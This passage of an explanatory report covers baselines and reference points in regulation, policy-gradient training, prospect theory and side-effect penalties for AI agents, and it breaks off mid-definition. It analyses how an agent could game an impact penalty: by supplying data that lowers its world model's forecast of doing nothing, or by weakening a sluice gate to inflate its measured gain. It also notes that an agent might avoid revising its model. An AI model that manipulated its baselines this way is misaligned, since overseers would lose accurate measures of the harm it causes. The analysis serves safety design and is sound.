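# Choosing reference points and baselines for agents whose world models change

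## What a baseline is and when the choice of one matters

A baseline is whatever someone compares an outcome with to call it better, worse or merely different. It may be a state of the world, a course of events, a way of behaving or a single number. People often leave it unstated. A doctor who says a drug worked may mean that the patient is healthier than last week, or healthier than she would have been without it. Baselines appear in cost-benefit analysis, the economics of gains and losses, philosophical accounts of harm, and machine learning, where engineers use them both to stabilize training and to discourage a system from disturbing its surroundings.

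Many baselines are predictions. When a patient takes a drug, nobody can observe how the same week would have gone without it, so someone has to estimate that. A better estimate changes the baseline even though nothing about the patient has changed. This problem is greatest for agents that learn, because their predictions keep changing.

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a program, a firm or a person. A state describes how things stand at one moment, and a reward is a numerical score that a designer attaches to states or actions. A policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent's world model is the part of it that predicts what follows from each action, including doing nothing. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows a given policy.

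Regulators use baselines routinely. The United States Environmental Protection Agency compares every major rule it proposes with a baseline, which EPA (2024), *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, defines as the best assessment of "the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". Analysts describe the present (the pollution, the firms, the exposed population, the rules in force) and project it forward twice, once without the new rule and once with it. The difference between the projections is the rule's effect. If the regulated industry is already shrinking, simply comparing pollution before and after the rule would credit the rule with cuts that would have happened anyway. Both the costs and the benefits of the rule tend to be smaller when measured against the projected baseline.

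The world without a rule is easy to confuse with the world as it is now. EPA (2010), the previous edition of the guidelines, defined the baseline as the world without the rule, but two paragraphs later equated it with "the current state of the world". "Status quo" can likewise mean either how things are now or how they would continue if nobody intervened. Sometimes more than one projection is defensible. In 2019, the EPA repealed a 2015 rule on which waters count as "Waters of the United States". Nobody knew how many states would keep regulating their waters at the 2015 standard, so the agency calculated the effects of the repeal against several baselines.

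### One outcome, two verdicts

Suppose an agent manages a reservoir that stands at 100 units, and its world model predicts that the level will stay at 100 if the agent does nothing. The agent acts, and the level ends at 80. By this model, the action caused a loss of 20 units. Further training then revises the model, perhaps because new data reveal a leak in the dam, and the revised model predicts that the level would have fallen to 60 had the agent done nothing. The same action, with the level still at 80, now counts as a gain of 20 units.

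Deciding which verdict is right requires evidence about the dam, because the disagreement is about a level that never occurred and so cannot be read from the gauge. But an observer who compares the reservoir with its starting level finds a loss of 20 under either model, because the starting level of 100 was measured and the leak does not change it. Under the old model, the starting level and the level without the agent happened to be the same, so nobody had reason to say which one they meant.

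A comparison of this kind has three parts, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, separate in a formula. An impact regularizer is a penalty that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward to discourage large changes to the environment. With the notation slightly shortened, the reward in state $s_t$ at time $t$ becomes

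$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down, and $b_t$ is the baseline. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between outcome and baseline into a number, and the scale $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much that number weighs against everything else. The EPA's analysts make the same three choices when they project a world without the rule, measure the difference in pollution damage, and convert it into dollars to compare it with the cost of compliance.

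Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give a slightly different list: a default world, a measure of impact and a prediction model. The lists are compatible. Most baselines come from the prediction model, so revising it purely to improve forecasts can also reverse a judgement about conduct.

The deviation measure can hide the reversal. If $d$ is the absolute difference, the reservoir at 80 deviates by 20 from both a baseline of 100 and a baseline of 60. The penalty stays the same when the model changes, even though it was for water lost under the old model and is for water saved under the new one.

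### When the baseline drops out

For many purposes the choice of baseline does not matter. Suppose the agent has three options, the last of which is doing nothing, and the revised model predicts that they will leave the reservoir at 80, 70 and 60. Measured from a baseline of 100, the options score −20, −30 and −40. Measured from 60, they score 20, 10 and 0, with the same order and the same gaps between them. In general, if $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $c$ is any constant, $U(a) - c$ exceeds $U(a') - c$ exactly when $U(a)$ exceeds $U(a')$.

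Revising the model did change which option is best, since the old model predicted 100 from doing nothing. But it did so by changing the predicted yield of an option, which would have affected an agent with no baseline in the same way. The effects of the forecast and the baseline are worth separating, because a change in behaviour after a model revision is easy to blame on the baseline when the forecast alone explains it.

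The constant cancels only if it is the same for every option. The EPA guidelines therefore tell analysts to rank regulatory options against one common baseline, and warn them not to combine results from different baselines.

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, exploits this freedom on purpose. In a policy-gradient method the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the training algorithm moves them in the direction that raises expected reward. It samples an action, records the reward that follows and shifts the log-probability of that action in proportion to the reward. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expected push on the parameters in state $s$ is then

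$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Engineers usually replace $Q(s,a)$ with $Q(s,a) - b(s)$, where the baseline $b(s)$ may depend on the state but not on the action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the short proof that this leaves the expected push unchanged. The term that the baseline contributes is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

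The first step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ and takes $b(s)$ outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The second step uses the fact that the action probabilities sum to one for any parameters. An increase in one action's probability must be offset by decreases in others, so the gradients of the probabilities sum to zero when they are all weighted equally.

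In the reservoir example, suppose the agent acts with probability $p$, for a reward of 80, and does nothing with probability $1-p$, for a reward of 60. Let $p$ itself be the parameter, currently one half. The derivative of the log-probability is then 2 for acting and −2 for doing nothing. With no baseline, the gradient estimate from a single sample is 160 if the agent acts and −120 if it does nothing, which averages to 20. The two estimates become −40 and 80 with a baseline of 100, and 40 and 0 with a baseline of 60, but the average is still 20. With a baseline of 70, both estimates are exactly 20, so there is no noise.

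That 70 is the state value, the agent's own average expectation in its present situation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a common choice of baseline. The difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the state value is the advantage of the action. Training keeps revising the estimate of the state value, but by the proof these revisions do not affect the goal. The baseline need not be accurate. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) extends the result to random baselines, provided that the baseline is independent of the sampled response. For example, engineers training language models generate several responses to one prompt and subtract from each response's reward the average reward of the others.

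The freedom has limits because the proof concerns an average over samples and assumes exact probabilities. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) studies natural policy gradient, a faster variant, in settings where each update uses one sampled action. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every sampled action becomes more likely, even a bad one. A run of unlucky samples can then, with nonzero probability, drive the policy permanently towards an inferior action. Subtracting the state value and controlling the step size makes the method converge to the best policy with probability one. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. The usual explanation, that baselines reduce variance, does not account for this result because the variance is unbounded either way.

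The assumption of exact probabilities can fail because the software that generates a language model's responses often runs a slightly different policy from the one in training. Engineers correct for the mismatch by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, and they cap extreme ratios to keep the estimate stable. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios the baseline no longer cancels out, so adding a constant to every reward alters the gradient. Revising such a baseline therefore leaves the training objective the same but can still affect the result.

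### When the baseline makes a difference

Four conditions prevent the cancellation even when the averages are exact. One is that the baseline depends on the action as well as the state. The baseline then can't be taken outside the sum in the proof, and Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* that it can bias the gradient.

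The same problem arises outside training whenever the baseline depends on what the agent does. Suppose one plan leaves the reservoir at 80 when it would otherwise have been at 60, a gain of 20. In a second plan, the agent first weakens a sluice gate, so that the reservoir would drain to 40 if the agent did nothing more, and then holds the level at 70. The second plan scores higher, with a gain of 30, even though it leaves less water. Some baselines in use depend on the agent's actions in this way. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Lindner and colleagues discuss, is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so it starts from a situation that the agent's earlier actions helped produce.

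An agent can also shift the baseline without touching the reservoir, if it can affect the model that computes the prediction. If data supplied by the agent lowers the forecast for doing nothing from 60 to 40, an outcome of 80 counts as a gain of 40 instead of 20, with no extra water behind the dam. Naiff and Goel set this possibility aside in a footnote by assuming that the agent does not tamper with its own world model. That is a strong assumption for an agent that learns as it acts, because its ordinary choices already determine which data the model learns from. Reward can favour the choices that lower the forecast, whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to cheat.

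The baseline also affects the decision when gains and losses are weighted unequally. People commonly feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion, and designers build asymmetries into artificial agents too. Two deviation measures that Naiff and Goel review differ in this respect. Relative reachability counts only reductions in the agent's ability to reach various states, while attainable utility counts any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a list of goals.

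An example shows the effect of such a choice. The revised model forecasts that the reservoir will end at 60 if the agent does nothing and at 80 if it pumps water in, which costs 15. The table gives the total score under these forecasts, including the cost of pumping, for three deviation measures and two baselines, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Deviation measure | Baseline 100: pump | Baseline 100: do nothing | Baseline 60: pump | Baseline 60: do nothing |
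|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shortfall (a surplus earns credit) | −35 | −40 | 5 | 0 |
| Losses only | −35 | −40 | −15 | 0 |
| Any change | −35 | −40 | −35 | 0 |

With the plain shortfall, pumping is better by 5 whichever baseline the designer picks. With the other two measures, the decision depends on the baseline, and an agent that adopts the revised figure of 60 lets the reservoir drain. Raising $\lambda$ does not make this agent pump, because against a baseline of 60 there is no shortfall to prevent. This is acceptable if the penalty is only meant to stop the agent from causing damage itself, since the agent did not cause the leak, but it is a failure for a designer who wanted the agent to look after the reservoir. An accurate forecast caused that failure by lowering the baseline.

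Finally, the baseline matters when it serves as a threshold for harm. A rule that forbids the agent to leave the reservoir lower than it would otherwise have been divides outcomes into permitted and forbidden rather than ranking them. Subtracting a different baseline from every outcome keeps their order but can change which ones fall below zero and are therefore forbidden. A court or safety filter that applies this rule would forbid a level of 80 under the old model but permit every level from 60 upwards under the revised one.

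### Two kinds of model revision

The revision in the reservoir example is a re-estimation. The old and new models describe the world by the same quantity, the reservoir's level, and differ only in their predictions of it. A re-estimation can move the baseline a long way, but the old and new baselines remain comparable, and the deviation measure and value function still apply to both.

An ontology change replaces the states or categories a model uses to describe the world. Suppose a new model treats the reservoir and the groundwater beneath it as one body of water, tracking pressure and flow at thousands of points, and has no variable for the reservoir's level. This doesn't make the old baseline of 100 false, but the new model no longer computes the quantity it refers to, so somebody has to supply a translation. If the translation counts only water behind the dam, the total is 60 if the agent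 does nothing and 80 if it acts, so the action kept 20 units there. If the translation also counts water that seeped into the ground, and all the missing water went there, the total is 100 either way and the action made no difference. More data about the dam can't settle which translation to use, because both are based on the same facts about where the water is.

An ontology change can also affect other parts of the comparison. One proposal that Naiff and Goel describe would measure impact over billions of chosen features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or a closing price on the Shanghai stock exchange. Such a measure cannot be computed once the model stops representing those features. Lindner and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced systems might change their own features to predict better, leaving designers without control over how fine-grained those features are.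 The policy-gradient baseline is again the easy case. An engineer can replace the old $b(s)$ with one fitted to the new states, since the proof holds for any function of the state.

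## Valuing outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point

A reference point is the baseline from which a valuation measures gains and losses when it treats the two differently. The best-known example is in prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. The older theory, expected utility, assigns a value to each final outcome, such as a person's total wealth, and averages those values, weighted by probability. In prospect theory, people instead value changes from a reference point and are loss averse, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Each additional dollar gained or lost also matters less the further the outcome already is from the reference point.

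Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put this into a formula. For a change of $x$ from the reference point, the value is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\kappa\,(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the coefficient of loss aversion. (Economists usually write it as $\lambda$, which this report already uses for the scale of an impact penalty.) Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with a series of sure amounts while a computer narrowed down the amount at which each student switched. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median $\kappa$ was 2.25. The students received a flat fee and did not play the gambles. The figure of 2.25 is now a default in economic models, despite the small sample.

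Some of the raw answers show the effect of the reference point more clearly than the fitted curve does. The median student would accept an even chance of losing \$100 only if the other side of the bet paid at least \$202. Students also compared an even chance of losing \$20 or winning \$50 with an even chance of losing \$50 or winning some larger sum. They wanted that larger sum to be \$112, so an extra \$30 of possible loss required an extra \$62 of possible gain. Tversky and Kahneman then raised all the fixed amounts by \$70, so nobody could lose money. Students now needed only an extra \$29 in the better outcome to make up for getting \$30 less in the worse one. Seventy dollars is too small a part of anyone's wealth to explain this drop, but it moved every outcome to the same side of the reference point.

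### One gamble, three reference points

Suppose a person can either take \$150 for certain or accept an even chance of ending with \$100 or \$200. The table gives the value of each option under the 1992 estimates.

| Reference point | \$150 for certain | Even chance of \$100 or \$200 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 31.3 | 28.8 | certain sum |
| \$150 | 0 | −19.5 | certain sum |
| \$200 | −70.4 | −64.7 | gamble |

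From \$100, the certain sum is a gain of \$50 and the gamble is an even chance of gaining \$100 or nothing. The second \$50 adds less value than the first, so the person takes the certain sum. From \$200, the certain sum is a loss of \$50 and the gamble is an even chance of losing \$100 or nothing. The second \$50 of loss hurts less than the first, so the person gambles. Loss aversion affects neither choice, because it multiplies the values of both options by the same factor. It determines the choice in the middle case, where the gamble mixes a gain with a loss.

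The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a probability of one half has a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. Including these weights doesn't change any of the three choices.

The sums of money are the same in every row. If the reference point of \$200 came from a forecast, replacing it with a more accurate forecast of \$100 would switch this person from seeking risk to avoiding it, without changing either option or her beliefs about them. In the reservoir example, by contrast, part of the change in behaviour came from new information about what the options would yield.

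### Holdings, goals and expectations

Kahneman and Tversky did not specify how people form their reference points. The economist Masatlioglu points out that this makes it hard to derive general predictions from the theory or to test it. A researcher who can choose the reference point after seeing the data can make the theory fit nearly any result.

The usual assumption is that people compare outcomes with the status quo, meaning what they currently have. The lecture notes *Reference Point Effects* describe an experiment in which some participants received a mug and could sell it to others who had none. If owning a mug did not affect how much people valued it, about 11 mugs should have changed hands in each session, but the four sessions produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median seller valued the mug at \$5.25 and the median buyer at \$2.75. Economists call this gap the endowment effect. Loss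 aversion explains it if owners count giving up a mug as a loss and buyers count getting one as a gain.

The reference point might also be a goal. Several studies of taxi drivers in New York found that drivers who earned more early in the day tended to stop sooner, as if they had a daily target and lost interest once they reached it, although the researchers disagree strongly about how common this is. If targets were fixed, people would work less whenever wages rose, but stadium vendors are more likely to turn up on days when they can expect to earn more, and bicycle messengers sign up for more shifts when their commission goes up.

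Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, reconcile these findings by making the target depend on what the driver expected to earn. A driver who expects a good day sets a higher target and keeps working, while one who has an unexpectedly good morning passes the target early and may go home. In their model, a person who gets a bundle of goods $c$ after expecting a bundle $r$ has utility

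$$u(c \mid r) = \sum_k \Big[ m_k(c_k) + \mu\big(m_k(c_k) - m_k(r_k)\big) \Big].$$

Here $m_k(c_k)$ is the ordinary value of having the amount $c_k$ of good $k$, whatever the person expected. The function $\mu$ adds the feeling of gain or loss. In the simplest version it equals $\eta x$ for a gain of $x$ and $-\kappa \eta x$ for a loss of $x$, where $\eta$ is the weight of these feelings relative to ordinary value. Because the sum has a separate term for each good, a person who buys shoes can feel a gain of shoes and a loss of money at once.

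Expectations are usually uncertain, so the reference point can be a probability distribution $G$ instead of a single bundle. If $F$ is the distribution of what the person may actually get, her utility is the average over all pairs of outcome and expectation:

$$U(F \mid G) = \iint u(c \mid r)\, dG(r)\, dF(c).$$

Someone who expected \$0 or \$100 with equal probability and gets \$50 feels half of a \$50 gain and half of a \$50 loss. With $\eta = 1$, $\kappa = 2.25$ and ordinary value equal to dollars, this comes to $25 - 56.25 = -31.25$, so she is disappointed even though \$50 is the average of what she expected.

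Kőszegi and Rabin's model takes the reference point from a person's recent beliefs about the outcome. If people compared each outcome with what they expected at the moment it arrived, they could never feel a gain or a loss, because they would already know what they were getting. A person who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected \$100 will not come adjusts her forecast immediately, but she still feels the missing money as a loss because her reference point takes longer to change. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that choosing which beliefs count as recent takes judgement. The model therefore narrows the question of what the reference point is to how quickly it changes.

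A person's expectations also cover her own behaviour, which can make her plans self-fulfilling. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a shopper values a pair of shoes at \$1, before counting gains and losses, and knows the price in advance. If she expects to buy, leaving without the shoes is a loss, which pushes her to buy. If she expects not to buy, spending money is a loss, which holds her back. With the same values of $\eta$ and $\kappa$ as before, she would carry out either plan if she expected to, at any price between about \$0.62 and \$1.63. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. If she can pick the best such plan, she buys when the price is below \$1, as she would without a reference point.

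This agreement with ordinary economics disappears when the price is uncertain. Suppose the shopper thinks the shoes might be free and otherwise expects a price far too high to pay. She then finds an unexpected price in between. If she gave the free shoes a 10% chance, she will pay up to about \$0.65. If she gave them a 90% chance, she will pay up to about \$0.96, because she had already counted on having them. The more optimistic forecast raises the most she will pay by nearly half, although she has learned nothing about the shoes and both they and her money are worth the same to her.

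### Which reference point people use

Many classic experiments cannot show whether people's reference point is what they currently hold or what they expect to hold. Someone who has just received a mug probably also expects to take it home. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the same problem affects virtually all of the evidence for current holdings, and they point to cases where holdings and expectations differ. In a field experiment with sports card collectors, List (2003) found an endowment effect among inexperienced traders but a much smaller and statistically insignificant one among experienced traders. Experienced traders may expect to part with whatever they acquire, and so not count selling it as a loss. But trading experience could also change people in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

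Later experiments changed people's expectations directly. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave participants a mug and told them they had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Everyone owned a mug, but those told 10% were more inclined to keep it when asked, as the expectation-based theory predicts. In a second experiment, a higher chance of receiving an item for free raised the price participants put on it by 20 to 30%.

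*Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler et al., 2011) tested the same idea with work. Participants counted zeros in tables for a small payment per table and could stop whenever they liked. They knew that a random draw would then give them either their earnings or a fixed sum, which was €3 for one group and €7 for the other. The fixed sum did not change the payment for another table, so a person without a reference point should have ignored it. But participants with the higher fixed sum worked longer, and many people stopped exactly when their earnings matched the fixed sum. Stopping there meant they would get the same pay whichever way the draw went, so it could not disappoint them.

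These results have not held up well. Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from leading journals, including one from each of these two papers. Eleven of the 18 findings were statistically significant again, but neither of these two was. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, varied how likely participants were to keep an item and found little sign that expectations alone made them want to keep it. The failed replications suggest that the first estimates were too large, though they don't show that the effects are zero.

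In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) estimated a general model in which each participant might follow any of several rules for setting a reference point, rather than testing one candidate at a time. They used choices between gambles with payoffs of up to a week's salary. The most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, which is the best outcome a person can guarantee herself through her choice. They found little support for expectations as reference points. In the earlier gamble, the security level is the certain \$150, which corresponds to the middle row of the table and predicts a cautious choice.

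Theorists have studied the security level far less than they have studied expectations, and it responds differently when a world model changes. It depends only on the worst outcome that the model predicts for each option. A revision that makes good outcomes more likely does not change it, but discovering one new way for things to go wrong can lower it sharply. Baillon and colleagues studied choices between gambles with stated odds, so their result may not carry over to settings such as a job, where people form expectations over months. Still, the human evidence gives only weak support for expectation-based reference points, so building an agent around them is a design decision.

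### The cost of news

If people can feel a gain or loss when an outcome differs from what they expected, they can presumably also feel one when the expectation itself changes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, build a model on this idea. A person's utility in period $t$ is

$$u_t = m(c_t) + \sum_{\tau \ge t} \gamma_{t,\tau}\, n(F_{t,\tau} \mid F_{t-1,\tau}),$$

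where $F_{t,\tau}$ is what she believes in period $t$ about her consumption in period $\tau$. The function $n$ turns the change from last period's beliefs into a feeling of gain or loss. The weight $\gamma_{t,\tau}$ is 1 for news about the present and may be smaller for news about the future. Setting all the weights on future periods to zero means that only the outcome itself causes a gain or loss, as in the 2006 model.

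To compare two sets of beliefs, the person ranks the outcomes in each from worst to best and compares them percentile by percentile. If she expected an even chance of 0 or 100 and now expects a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 100, she feels the loss of a 10% chance of 100. Kőszegi and Rabin chose this rule because comparing every new possibility with every old one, as in their earlier model, would make her feel gains and losses even when her beliefs had not changed.

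The model makes news unpleasant on average. A person with consistent beliefs cannot expect her own forecast to rise, because if she did, she would raise it now. The possible increases and decreases in the forecast must therefore balance once each is weighted by its probability. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the forecast. Upward changes contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}E|\Delta|$ to the average and downward changes take away the same amount, but the downward ones count $\kappa$ times as much. The expected feeling is therefore

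$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\, E|\Delta| - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta\, E|\Delta| = -\tfrac{1}{2}\eta(\kappa - 1)\,E|\Delta|.$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $\kappa = 2.25$, an even chance of good or bad news of size $D$ is worth $0.5D - 1.125D = -0.625D$. This figure depends on how one reads the 1992 estimate of 2.25. People's choices reflect both the feeling of loss and the ordinary value of what they lose. If the 2.25 ratio describes the two combined, $\kappa$ must be 3.5 and the news is worth $-1.25D$, which is twice as bad. The value is negative for any $\kappa$ above 1.

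Suppose the reservoir's manager is an agent with these preferences, and it expects the level to end at 80. An inspection of the dam would raise the forecast to 100 or lower it to 60, with equal probability. The inspection is free and does not affect the water, but the agent expects to lose 12.5 units of value from it. If the agent would otherwise never learn the dam's condition, it will order the inspection only when it can use the result to gain more than 12.5 units.

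Such an agent need not avoid all learning. Kőszegi and Rabin show that if it will see the final level anyway, learning everything at once and immediately is at least as good as any other way of receiving the same information. The agent dislikes getting the news in pieces. In their example, a person will receive either 0 or 1 with equal probability and may see an imperfect preview. If news about the future counts as much as news about the present, waiting for the result gives her an average net loss of 0.31. A preview that is right three times out of four raises this loss to 0.39, because it can raise hopes that the result then disappoints. With a perfect preview, the loss is 0.31 again. The imperfect preview becomes worthwhile only if news about the future weighs less than half as much as news about the present.

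This matters for an agent that keeps revising its world model, because the net losses from successive revisions add up even when the revisions cancel out. A forecast that moves once by $D$, up or down with equal probability, produces an expected net loss of $0.625D$. A forecast that moves a hundred times by $D/10$, with the same odds each time, has the same uncertainty about where it will end but produces an expected net loss of $6.25D$. An agent that updates after every observation would therefore expect ten times the net loss of one that saves its observations and updates once. This would give an agent a reason to revise its model rarely and in large batches, even where frequent revision led to better decisions.

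The derivation assumes that the forecast moves up and down equally on average. This holds for an agent that updates correctly on evidence, judged by its own beliefs, but it may not hold during training. If a model starts out too optimistic, training will mostly lower its forecasts, and each correction of size $D$ reduces the reward by $2.25D$ with no gain to offset it. An engineer who knows about the bias can predict these losses even though the agent can't. The designer's simplest remedy is to leave changes of forecast out of the reward and score only outcomes, which people cannot choose to do for themselves.

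The evidence that people dislike receiving news in pieces is indirect. In an experiment by Gneezy and Potters (1997), participants could bet part of \$2 on a lottery with favourable odds. One group chose its bets and saw the result every round, while the other chose its bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet much less. Since that group also had more chances to change its bets, Bellemare and colleagues (2005) added a group that saw every result but could change its bets only every three rounds. They found that frequent feedback explained most of the difference. Haigh and List (2005) found a larger effect among professional traders than among students. All three studies measured how much people bet, and Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that they know of no research that tests the dislike directly.

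### Money pumps

If an agent's preferences change as its reference point moves, a trader might also be able to exploit it. The trader could offer a series of exchanges, each of which the agent welcomes, that leave it with what it had at the start, minus a fee. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many regard vulnerability to one as a sign of irrational preferences.

For example, a person who expected \$200 but holds a certain \$150 will, by the 1992 formula, pay \$3 to exchange it for the earlier gamble. If her reference point then drops to \$100 before anyone settles the gamble, she will pay another \$3 to change back, leaving her with a certain \$144 instead of \$150. To profit from her again, the trader must wait for her reference point to rise. If her expectations follow the evidence, the trader cannot predict when that will happen without knowing more than she does. A trader who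 supplies her evidence is better able to predict it.

Here the reference point moved for reasons unrelated to the trades. When people compare outcomes with what they own, the trades themselves move it, and loss aversion offers some protection against trading in cycles. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that if a person is willing to leave her reference point for another riskless bundle, she will not trade back once that bundle becomes her reference point. In the simple version of their model, where $\mu$ consists of two straight lines, longer cycles are impossible too. An agent with $\eta = 1$ and $\kappa = 2.25$ accepts a trade only if the ordinary value of what it gains is at least 1.625 times that of what it gives up. Ordinary value therefore rises with every trade, so the agent cannot return to a bundle it has traded away.

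Diminishing sensitivity can break this protection. Suppose an agent holds plenty of seven goods, values each good separately by the prospect-theory formula with an exponent of one half, and uses its current holdings as the reference point. A trader offers it one unit of each of six goods in exchange for six units of the seventh. The six gains are worth 6 in total, while the loss counts as $2.25 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 5.5$, so the agent accepts and would pay a small fee to do so. The trader repeats the offer until each of the seven goods has been the one given up. By then the agent has given up six units of each good and received six units of each, so it has what it started with, minus the fees.

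If the agent had kept its original holdings as the reference point, it would have refused the second trade. The pump depends both on the reference point moving and on how strongly the curve bends. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, this particular scheme needs more than 860 goods, so it is irrelevant to a shopper but perhaps not to a program that scores thousands of quantities separately.

Economists have dealt with cycles by excluding them. *On the theory of reference dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2003) presents a theory in which reference points change in the course of trade. It makes the usual assumptions about consumers' preferences from any fixed reference point, and adds only a technical condition about continuity and a rule against cycles of pairwise choice. People can still favour what they have under this theory, so someone can be reluctant to trade without being open to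 exploitation. But the rule is an assumption, and having a reference point doesn't guarantee that an agent will satisfy it, especially if the agent acquired its preferences through training.

Sugden (2003), in *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility*, extends the approach to uncertain reference points. In a restricted form of his theory, one function measures how satisfying each final state is, and a separate part describes attitudes to gaining and losing satisfaction. Under some weak further assumptions, this form also excludes cycles. A designer may find this kind of structure easier to build in than a general ban on cycles, which would require checking every possible sequence of trades.

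An agent that can foresee the whole series of offers might also protect itself by reasoning backwards from the last one, seeing that the early trades lead to a loss, and refusing to start. *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that this stops the standard pump, but also describes another that works on agents with foresight if the exploiter is persistent. Foresight is also hard for an agent whose world model is still changing, because it would have to predict its future reference points as well as its future offers. Freezing the reference point for the length of a negotiation is a cruder defence that needs no such prediction, but the agent then judges every offer by a forecast that may be out of date.

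## Baselines for measuring an agent's side effects

A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking vases would not protect the many other things the robot could damage, and nobody can list them all. Researchers call such damage a side effect, a change that the task does not require and the reward does not cover. To discourage side effects in general, designers can use the impact penalty from the first section. The agent then receives $R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$, so it loses reward whenever the state $s_t$ differs from the baseline $b_t$.

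Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that makes an omelette. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking into a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the agent from breaking either the eggs or the vase.

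Economists infer reference points from people's choices, but here the designer has to pick the baseline. Several natural picks make agents behave strangely.

### Defining the baselines

Suppose the agent has an action $\varnothing$ that amounts to doing nothing, and let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the agent takes it. (If chance plays a part, $I(s)$ is a probability distribution over states.) Write $I^t(s)$ for the result of $t$ such steps in a row. The three most common baselines are

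$$\begin{aligned}
b_t &= s_0 && \text{(starting state)}\\
b_t &= I^t(s_0) && \text{(initial inaction)}\\
b_t &= I(s_{t-1}) && \text{(stepwise inaction).}
\end{aligned}$$

The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent started running. The initial inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing.

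The baselines need different amounts of prediction. The starting state baseline needs none, because the starting state can be recorded. The stepwise baseline requires the world model to predict one step ahead from a state the agent has just been in. The initial inaction baseline requires a prediction covering the whole time since the start, so errors can build up.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had earlier proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody managed to switch the agent on. In their design, the signal that starts the agent passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write $X$ for the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ for the event that it doesn't. With the notation slightly changed, the agent maximises

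$$U = u - \mu D, \qquad D = \max_{V}\, \big| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

Here $u$ is the agent's ordinary goal, $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty $D$, and $V$ ranges over the possible values of a very large set of variables that describe the world. $D$ is one of several penalties that Armstrong and Levinstein consider. The gas gives $\neg X$ a small but nonzero probability, so the agent can estimate what the world would be like if $\neg X$ occurred.

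A baseline in which the agent does nothing can differ from one in which it was never switched on, because people react to an agent they know is running. A family with a cleaning robot may leave the dishes for it. If the robot then does nothing, the dishes stay dirty, but if it had never been switched on, the family would have washed them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the agent in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. They also note that if the signal to switch the agent on failed, the engineers would probably try again. The agent must therefore leave later attempts out of its calculation, because otherwise the baseline meant to exclude the agent would soon include it.

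### What the penalties compare

The simplest deviation measure counts how many things differ from the baseline. It treats pushing a box across the floor like wedging it in a corner where nobody can get it out. Researchers therefore prefer to compare what the agent could still do from each state. Let $\rho(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if the trip takes time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability as the average loss of reachability over all states:

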